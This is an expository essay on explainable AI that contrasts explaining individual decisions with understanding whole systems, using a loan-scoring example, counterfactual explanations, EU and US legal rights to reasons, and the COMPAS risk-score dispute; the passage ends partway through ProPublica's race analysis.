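# Explaining AI Decisions and Understanding AI Systems: Whether the First Can Be Done and Whether It Detracts from the Second

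## What is meant by explaining a decision and by understanding a system

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into methods for telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use systems whose workings nobody can fully follow, and the people affected often want reasons. Researchers dispute whether the reasons given for a complex system's output can accurately reflect what it computed. Some critics add that producing reasons draws attention away from understanding the system itself, and others hold that people can control such systems without explanations. Much of the disagreement depends on what the parties mean by "explain" and "understand".

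A small example makes the difference concrete. A lender scores each applicant, with all amounts in thousands, by the formula

score = 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt

and approves anyone who reaches 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 15 scores 15 − 6 = 9, and the lender refuses her. Anyone who can do the sum can see why. The same person can see what would have changed the result (an income of 32, or debts of 12.5) and how the rule treats everybody else, because the rule is one line long.

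Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that has billions of parameters and has learned from past loans. The network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and applies a non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Under the formula, another 1,000 of income adds half a point whatever the debt. In a non-linear network, as Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI*, the effect of the same 1,000 depends on the values of all the other inputs, so "how much did income count?" no longer has one answer. Even if the weights are open to view, reading a billion of them at one a second would take more than thirty years, and the reader would still not know what any of them had to do with income or debt.

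Whether such a network counts as explainable depends partly on what the word means. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable, because the output can be deduced from a list of every weight, connection and input value, much as 9 can be deduced from the lender's formula. Páez disagrees. One of his arguments, that nobody can verify which weights the network is using, looks weak because a developer who has the file can read them. His better argument is that the list does not connect inputs to output in a way a person can grasp. An applicant who received a billion numbers would have a complete derivation of her refusal but would still not understand why the lender had refused her.

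### Four things people ask for

The applicant wants to know why the system produced this output. The lender's risk manager wants to know how it works in general, and how it will score people unlike any it has scored before. A regulator may ask why the lender built it this way, for example why debt has a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.2, or why the threshold is 10. If the refusal was wrong, someone has to account for it. All of these are called requests for explanation, but meeting one seldom meets another.

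Different people can want different explanations of the same decision. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that the car did it to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

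Even the applicant's question can mean two things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The sum 15 − 6 = 9 fully answers the first, but it does not show that people with her income and debts tend to default. A lender's model may predict well from proxies that do not cause default.

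The reasons behind a design can be missing even when its rules are visible. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. It could print the rule but did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey encountered this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the printed rules helped them little (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, 1983). The lender's formula likewise does not include the reason for the 0.4.

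Records of the design process can fill some of that gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) uses the computer scientist Joshua Kroll's ambitious notion of traceability, in which people should be able to understand a system's outputs through the process of its design and development. The engineering standard in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) requires only that one can establish relationships between such things as requirements, parts of the system and tests. The same work points out that a traced record does not show whether a choice was justified. A log can record who set the weight on debt, when, and from which data, without showing whether the choice was a good one.

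*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) follows the OECD in using "accountability" to mean making the appropriate organisations or people responsible for a system's proper functioning. It treats explainability as one input to accountability, alongside traceability and auditability. If that is right, explanation is a means to accountability, and one can ask whether other means would be enough.

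### Understanding one output and understanding the system

Epistemologists distinguish understanding why something is the case from understanding an object, such as a subway network or a body of theory, which involves grasping how its parts depend on one another. The applicant seems to need the first kind of understanding and the risk manager the second. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), argues that the two cannot be entirely separated in the case of AI.

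Páez's example is the climate. Someone who has heard many times that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming. But he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. On Páez's view, he knows the cause without understanding why it has its effect. To answer such questions, he would need some grasp of the structure, chemistry and behaviour of the atmosphere. Understanding why one thing happened is therefore part of understanding the larger system, and a person who wants to understand a decision needs some understanding of the model that produced it.

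The same argument applies to the loan. If the lender tells the applicant only that her debts were too high, she has a true reason for the decision. But she cannot tell from it that paying off 2,000 would have left her at 9.8 and still without a loan, while earning 2,000 more would have brought her to 10. To work that out, she needs the weights, or at least a fairly accurate description of how the model behaves in cases like hers.

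How much the argument demands depends on the word "some", and Páez does not ask for a complete or even a strictly true account. A subway map distorts the distances between stations but still helps people cross the city. He thinks a simplified model of an opaque one can be useful in the same way, as long as its users know where it is unreliable. He is more doubtful about what users learn by changing an input and watching the output, because they generalise from little evidence. How little surely depends on the system. Anyone who knows the form of the lender's rule can work out both weights from the scores of two applicants with different ratios of debt to income, whereas a few hundred trials on a large network cover only a small fraction of its possible behaviour.

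The applicant may not need understanding at all. If she wants a loan next year, one true sentence about earning 2,000 more may be all she can use. In his later chapter, Páez notes that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed explanations of this form, meant them to help a person "act rather than merely understand". Páez's argument counts against the claim that a bare reason brings understanding, but it has much less force against giving a bare reason to help someone act.

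Páez also describes functional understanding, which means knowing what a thing is for and which inputs go with which outputs. An alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her, and also because a circuit has closed. A person can know the clock's purpose without knowing anything about the circuit. A lender who has only checked a model's predictions against past loans has roughly this kind of understanding. Páez considers it insufficient. A model can pick up patterns in old data that do not hold in new data, and after a harmful error, a record of past accuracy is not enough to determine who is to blame. A defender of testing could reply that tests can continue after the system goes into use, and that good records cover far more than accuracy.

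### The words

Different papers treat "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" as synonyms, as opposites, or as parts of one another. Gilpin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of purposes. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which different people pack different meanings, and complain that researchers shift between its technical and everyday senses.

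Authors also apply these words to different things. Zachary Lipton, whose 2016 essay many later authors follow, calls a model transparent if a person can understand how it works. Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretability" for how well a given audience understands what an explanation displays. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* places both explainability and interpretability under transparency. Sometimes the choice of word reflects emphasis. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called its programme "explainable" rather than "interpretable" or "transparent" AI partly to signal an interest in human psychology. Usage is still unsettled, and a 2025 technical specification from ISO, the international standards body, has "explainability and interpretability" in its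 title.

Páez calls the usage a "conceptual jumble" and would drop "explainable AI" in favour of "understandable AI". The trouble with this remedy is that an account of a refusal and a grasp of the lending system are different goods, and a person may get either without much of the other. It is better to keep both words and hold each to one sense:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a decision | An account that tells a person why a system produced this output for this input |
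| Understanding of the system | A grasp of how the system works as a whole, good enough to predict what it will do in new cases and to correct it |
| Opaque model | A model whose computation is too large or too unlike human concepts for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret |
| Readable model | A model, such as a short rule list or a points score, whose whole decision rule a person can follow; the literature says "inherently interpretable" |
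| Post-hoc explanation | An explanation that a separate procedure produces after an opaque model has given its output |
| Feature attribution | A post-hoc explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with an income of 32 you would have had the loan" |
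| Faithfulness | The degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed |
| Transparency | The availability of information about a system, including its purpose, data, design, tests and use |
| Traceability | Records that let a person follow an outcome back through the system's design, data, tests and operation |
| Accountability | An arrangement in which someone must answer for a system to a body that can judge and impose consequences |

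### From MYCIN to language models

Faithfulness was hardly a problem in MYCIN, because the program could explain a step by printing the rule it had run. As Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a physician answering a question, such as whether the patient had caught an infection in hospital, could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer, the conditions already established and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY showed the goal that the rule served, and HOW showed where an earlier conclusion had come from. Machine-learning models later predicted better than hand-written rules but contained nothing that a program could print as a reason.

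DARPA drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The agency wanted systems that could give users their rationale and convey how they would behave in future, so it was asking for both explanation and understanding. Gunning and Aha list "understanding individual decisions" and "understanding the overall model" as separate things to measure. The programme pursued three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, training models with a more readable structure, and probing a finished model from outside to infer an approximate one. Many of the best-known post-hoc methods use the third strategy, including LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which produce feature attributions. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that this strategy addresses the complexity of one algorithm by adding a second complex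 algorithm.

Language models can give reasons for their answers in ordinary language, sometimes before answering, in intermediate text known as a chain of thought. A user can now get a plausible reason by asking one more question, but that reason may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Understanding has meanwhile become harder to keep up because these models also write software. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner described hidden bugs in large codebases where AI generates code faster than people can maintain their understanding of it.

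There are four competing positions on what to do. The first is that whoever uses an AI system should explain each decision to the person it affects, with a post-hoc explanation if the model is opaque. The second is that people should build readable models where the stakes are high, so that the rule itself serves as the explanation. The third, held by supporters of mechanistic interpretability, is that people should study the opaque model until they understand it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that works out which internal parts of a neural network compute what, and tests this by changing them. The fourth is to rely on tests, records and audits. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) asks the central question of this position for AI agents, which is what logs and records of origin would make their behaviour accountable "without requiring full model interpretability".

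## The case for explaining each decision to the person it affects

Supporters of this position argue that an institution that makes an important decision about someone owes her its reasons, because she needs them to act. The applicant who scored 9 and was refused a loan might learn that the lender had recorded her debts wrongly. She might instead accept the figures but dispute how the lender weighed them, or accept the refusal and plan for a better result next year.

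### Why people might have a claim to reasons

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on a right to informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives under rules that institutions write, and they can look after their own interests only if they know how those rules apply to them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes two parts of her argument. People who know the rules can use them to pursue their own goals, and people who know why an institution made a decision can hold it to account and get mistakes corrected.

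Bram Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that people need autonomy, the ability to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences, and that they lack it if they do not know how their choices affect the decisions others make about them. This holds even when the decision is correct and nobody wants to contest it. A loan applicant who does not know what lenders reward cannot sensibly decide whether to use her savings to pay down her debts or take a training course.

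Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), is more concerned with power. AI systems create new power relations and intensify old ones, and he argues that whoever holds such power must have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures, even if the results are good. Explanations allow people to check that power. This argument may not require explaining every decision to the person it affects, since citizens might also check power through published rules and independent inspections.

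One reply to all three is that people care more about getting the right decision than about hearing the reasons for it. Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody knows, and if they preferred explainable systems to more accurate ones, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed. Buijsman connects this argument to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it produces the right outcome often enough. A criminal trial, the usual example, is just if it mostly convicts the guilty and frees the innocent.

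But a trial shows that this standard leaves out the chance to be heard. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie (2018) argue that defendants should be able to speak and present evidence even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing them. Few people would accept a machine that gave verdicts without hearing anyone, however accurate it was. It is less obvious that the same intuition extends to a refused phone contract, and most of these authors have high-stakes decisions in mind.

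Buijsman also argues on the critics' own terms. Even if only outcomes matter, he says, an institution gets better outcomes over time if people can correct its mistakes, and some mistakes are hard to correct unless the institution gives its reasons. Suppose the lender has recorded the applicant's debts as 15 when they are really 12. With the right figure she would have scored 15 − 4.8 = 10.2 and got the loan. She can find this error by looking at her data. Now suppose the figure of 15 includes a loan that she has guaranteed for her brother, who makes the monthly payments. The record is accurate, but she wants to dispute the lender's decision to treat a guarantee as a debt. She can do that only if she knows that the guarantee counted against her.

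Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) have proposed a way round this, in which the person suggests a different rule and the institution has to defend its own against it. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where the line between approval and refusal falls. Even if an alternative rule gave the applicant her loan, she would still have to say why it was better. He accepts that people can challenge a system as a whole if its owner publishes its purpose, its error rates and what it optimises for. But a system can be acceptable overall and still treat one person wrongly.

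Buijsman himself would allow some opaque models. He thinks an institution must be able to explain its final decision, and a person can sometimes do that while using an opaque system for support. A loan officer might use software to find missing documents, then decide on the application herself and give her own reasons. If the software's output is "refuse" and her job is to confirm it, she has no reasons of her own to give. Buijsman would therefore avoid systems whose output closely resembles the decision itself. Many lenders, however, want such systems because they save the officer's time.

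### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain an automated decision without explaining the model. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation holds only if everything else about her stays the same. It describes how the model's output depends on facts about her, but leaves out the model's millions of internal steps.

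A program can find these statements by turning the usual training procedure round. In training, the program keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are close to the right ones. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data until the output changes. Let x be her actual data, x′ the altered data, f the model, y′ the output she wants and d a measure of distance. The program looks for the x′ that minimises

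λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered data produce an output far from the target, and the second is large when the altered data are far from the person's real data. The number λ is the weight on the first term. The program solves the problem for one value of λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

Everything then depends on how one measures distance. As a sensible first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

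d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features, of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. To get it, one takes the median of a feature in the data, works out how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A feature that varies a lot between people can therefore change a lot at little cost.

The loan rule can be worked out by hand. The applicant has an income of 30, debts of 15 and a score of 9, and the target is 10. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for debt. With λ = 1, the best x′ has an income of 31.8 and a score of 9.9. With λ = 10, the income is 31.98 and the score 9.99, and as λ grows the income approaches 32. The program leaves her debts alone because reaching the target that way would take her farther from where she is now. An income of 32 is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 away, whereas debts of 12.5 are 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5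 away.

If the lender's customers had similar incomes and very different debts, the answer would change. With a MAD of 4 for income and 10 for debt, the extra income adds 0.5 to the distance and the lower debt adds only 0.25, so the program reports the lower debt. If the programmer uses unscaled squared distance, the program reports changes to both, with an income of about 31.2 and debts of about 14. Wachter and colleagues prefer the first kind of distance partly because it tends to change few features at once, which makes the result easier to state and understand.

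The search is harder with a neural network because it can get stuck at an x′ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and choose the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

Attackers use nearly the same search to fool image classifiers. They look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier label it differently, and often find one that people can barely see. The altered picture seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. An explanation must therefore describe someone who could exist, as well as someone whose details are close to those of the person affected. Wachter and colleagues did not think the method was ready for data such as photographs.

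They met a simpler version of this problem in their own experiments. They trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would give a student an average predicted grade. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the program produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which is far off the scale. The results became usable when they switched to the MAD distance. For example, one student recorded as Black would have had an average predicted grade if her LSAT score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and her race had been recorded as white.

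That last result shows that the network treated this student differently because of race. But race may still have influenced a decision when the counterfactual doesn't mention it, because the program reports only some of the changes that would have made a difference. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics on many decisions to be better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single ones.

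### Who chooses between correct explanations

The applicant's refusal has two short explanations. An income of 32 would have been enough, and so would debts of 12.5. Any number of combinations, such as an income of 31 with debts of 13.75, would give equally true explanations. Martens and colleagues warn that people who expect one definitive reason may take this variety as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. The lender decides which explanation she hears, or a programmer did so years ago by choosing a distance measure.

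That choice matters to her. If she has savings of 3,000, she could pay off 2,500 tomorrow and apply again. If she has no savings but could take on extra shifts, she would rather hear about the income. If the lender earns interest on her existing debts, it has a reason to tell her about income, and could do so without saying anything false.

Wachter and colleagues saw part of this problem. They point out that a single counterfactual may correctly name something the person cannot change, even though changing something else would have helped her. They propose giving several different counterfactuals and taking account of how easily a person can change each feature. This would work well for two features, but with two hundred, someone still has to select a handful, and a mathematical distance does not measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Two applicants can be equally far from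 an income of 32 even though one has been offered a promotion and the other is about to retire.

A change can also have side effects. Suppose the lender's model counts months in the current job as well as income. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job to reach 32 starts again at zero months and may score lower than before. The method ignores such connections because it treats the features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this by noting that the explanations can also tell people which of their data to check for errors. A typing error in the income field does not affect any other field, so independence is a reasonable assumption there. It is much less reasonable for advice about what to do next. They suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career, but someone would need to know how the two are related.

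A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee future approval. It describes the model that made the decision, and the lender may have replaced that model by the time the applicant has saved 2,500. A lender could agree to honour its explanations for a year, but the method doesn't require this.

Counterfactuals help most with self-advocacy when someone accepts the rules and wants to know how to meet them. They help less with contesting a decision. If the lender mentions the applicant's debts, she learns that debt mattered and can ask whether the lender counted the loan she guaranteed for her brother. But if it mentions only her income, she learns nothing about the guarantee and may never raise it.

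### The objection that explanations create dependence

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes a political objection to counterfactual explanations from governments. She grants that a correct explanation lets people bring about more. Others have argued that this is valuable because people need to make long-term plans, which an opaque bureaucracy can upset without giving them any way to recover. Pamuk worries that people have to take the explanation's advice on authority. They see neither the full reasons for the decision nor how reliable the procedure is, so they can only follow the advice or ignore it. If they badly need the outcome, they will follow it, and the state will have changed how they live.

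The selection problem makes this worse. Pamuk sees a danger of paternalism if officials choose the counterfactual they think best for her. If a program chooses at random or by a technical measure, nobody has properly considered her interests. She cannot know which happened unless someone tells her how the counterfactual was chosen.

Pamuk imagines the method being used in child protection, where some authorities already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose parents received advice from such a system on how to lower their risk score, such as arriving at appointments on time, giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents who feared losing a child, most of them poor, would have little choice but to follow the advice, even if it made no sense to them.

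The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has described a possible reply, though he was not writing about algorithms. People sometimes gain real power by placing themselves under someone else's direction, which he calls "empowering subjection". A parent who follows the advice and keeps her child has gained what she wanted most. Pamuk accepts this but answers that it is still subjection.

She also has to explain why this is worse than what social workers have always done, since they too tell parents what to change. She answers that parents can question a social worker and argue their case in person, and that human advice is more likely to make intuitive sense. She adds that people who comply with an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

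Pamuk's objection is strong when an institution that people cannot avoid gives them only a counterfactual. It is weaker for a lender with competitors, since an applicant who dislikes one lender's advice can go elsewhere. The objection supports giving people more than a counterfactual, including a justification of the system as a whole, as Pamuk recommends. It is not a reason to give no explanation, because a parent who knows only that her score is high depends on the agency just as much and has less idea what to do about it.

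### The dispute over the GDPR

The best-known legal argument about explanation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

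In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that none of this amounts to a right to have a particular decision explained. Only Recital 71 of the regulation mentions explaining a decision that has already been made, and recitals are introductory text without binding force. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which cover information that an organisation must give when it collects data, before it makes any decision. On this reading, a person can learn in general terms how the system works but has no right to know why it refused her.

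Wachter and colleagues' work on counterfactuals added further evidence that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR do not require explanations of individual decisions. Article 12(7) describes the purpose of the information under those articles as a "meaningful overview of the intended processing" and allows organisations to present it with standard icons. An icon could hardly explain an individual refusal. They therefore proposed counterfactual explanations that organisations could voluntarily give for every automated decision, whether or not the GDPR required them.

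Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for instance to exercise her right to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions, because anyone who has the full logic of a deterministic system and the inputs can work out the result. This is true of the lender's formula. For a network with billions of weights, the full logic would be useless to the applicant, so their case depends mainly on the word "meaningful". The wording of Article 15 gives them some support, because the right applies whenever a person asks, which can be after the decision, unlike the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

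### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the question in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

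An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK how it had profiled her. According to Antunes (2025), the company gave only limited explanations and claimed protection for its trade secrets. When CK tried to have the order enforced, the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what exactly the company had to tell her. In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the phone operator and the scoring company could each have claimed that the other was responsible for the decision.

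In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile, so a general description of the system is not enough. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. According to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment largely settles the old dispute in favour of a right to explanation, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers.

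The court suggested that the company might tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed as a voluntary measure eight years earlier. The court did not require the company to disclose its algorithm. It held that merely handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, and that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

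A counterfactual alone may still not be enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and "with an income of 32 you would have had the loan" does not reveal that the lender looked at her debts. It would probably be enough for the lender to name both features, say that income raises the score and debt lowers it, and state how large a change in each would have brought her score to 10. She would then have information on the procedure as well as reasons for the outcome. The lender would probably not have to defend its choice of 0.4 as the weight on debt.

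A company can no longer refuse to disclose information just by claiming trade secrecy. If it believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reported. Austrian law had generally excluded access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

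### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right. Article 86 applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about a person, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This covers some information on the procedure and, on a natural reading, the main reasons for the outcome. It does not require disclosure of the algorithm.

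The right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it applies even if a human made the final decision with the system's help. But it is narrower in that it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include creditworthiness assessment and recruitment, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that buys its scores from another company must obtain enough information from that company to give an explanation.

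It is doubtful whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from the August date. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August.

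But the Article 86 right exists only for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that defines them. A lender could argue that its scoring system does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the amended transitional rule, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if someone later changes its design significantly. A lender that keeps its present model could therefore stay outside the Act even longer, possibly for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, a person refused credit by an automated system has a much firmer claim under the GDPR.

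Bulgarian courts have already asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) what Article 86 means. In one case, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that Article 86 covers its automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court referred 17 questions (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making*, 2025). In another case, C-245/25, the referring court asks whether an institution satisfies Article 86 if an expert has checked the system's result using professional skill and experience (EU Law Radar). If the CJEU agreed, the institution could assure a person that the result was right without giving any reasons. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged in May that neither reference could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

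### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as later amended, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. This requirement applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

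This requires the lender to give reasons for the outcome, but not to describe its general procedure or disclose the algorithm. The reasons can also be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. A notice could therefore give the loan applicant's income as the reason without telling her that she was 2,000 short. She would know to check the income figure for errors, but she would not know how much she needed to earn.

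If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors the system scored. The commentary accepts various ways of finding the principal reasons and describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average.

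The lender can choose either method, and the two can give opposite answers. The loan applicant gets 15 points for her income and loses 6 for her debts. Suppose people who only just passed have an average income of 34 and average debts of 17.5, which gives them 17 points and −7 points. She scores 2 points lower than they do on income and 1 point higher on debt, so the notice gives income as the reason. Suppose also that all applicants have an average income of 28 and average debts of 10, which gives them 14 points and −4 points. She scores 1 point higher than this average on income and 2 points lower on debt, so the notice gives debt as the reason.

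Both calculations are easy because the formula gives each factor its own points. A neural network does not assign points this way, so a lender that uses one has to get the numbers from a feature attribution method before it can write the notice. The reasons the applicant receives are then only as accurate as that method's account of the network.

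## The case for models simple enough to read

A lender that scores applicants with a short formula does not need a separate method to find out why it refused one of them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should nearly always build readable models like this one instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. Analysts could still train an opaque model to see what accuracy they should be able to reach.

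### Two objections to post-hoc explanation

Suppose an analyst builds a simple model to explain the lender's neural network. If the simple model always matched the network, the lender could use it instead. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

This dilemma applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, which a counterfactual is not. "With an income of 32 you would have had the loan" is exactly true of the lender's formula, but the lender could not use it in place of the formula. Some philosophers also reply that an explanation can simplify without misleading anyone, as a scientific idealisation does. Rudin therefore needs her other argument, that an accurate explanation can still leave out too much.

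Her example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. She shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them, and researchers often hide this problem by printing only the map for the correct label. One photograph proves little about other methods, but an American refusal notice that gives only "income" as the reason also names a factor without explaining how it was used.

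### COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a set of scores that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculation secret. Officials fill in a 137-item questionnaire using interviews and criminal records, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10.

If people get 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with 137 entries has about a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But according to the company's *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items assess a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, concede that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 items. The two figures may be compatible, because the software combines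 items into subscales and the company may count each subscale as one input. The chance of an error would be about 23 per cent with 26 entries and 3 per cent with three.

How errors are handled matters more than how often they occur. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone had entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that he found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. With a public formula, he could have entered the right answer and compared the results. A simple formula does not prevent mistakes, however. In California, someone entered a defendant's record incorrectly into a very simple scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after his release.

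Secrecy also makes it hard to combine the score with other facts. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to add that herself. She cannot do this sensibly without knowing how much the defendant's age or record contributed to the score. Rudin prefers a points score like one she and Berk Ustun produced with machine learning. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release and subtracts one for being 40 or over, with three further items on past arrests. A total of 1 means a 50 per cent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1 per cent. A judge who thinks a drug treatment programme matters about as much as age can adjust the total by a point.

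That still leaves most of the decision unexplained. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a response to Rudin and her colleagues, objects that such scores only inform a judge's decision, and that no equation exists for the rest of it. Rudin and her colleagues accept that a human judge is a black box too. They reply that a judge who cannot understand the score must either ignore it or largely defer to it, and a court wants neither from an advisory tool.

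### The dispute over race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, using records from Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica also fitted a regression and reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to receive such a score than white defendants with the same age group, sex, prior offences and later offending.

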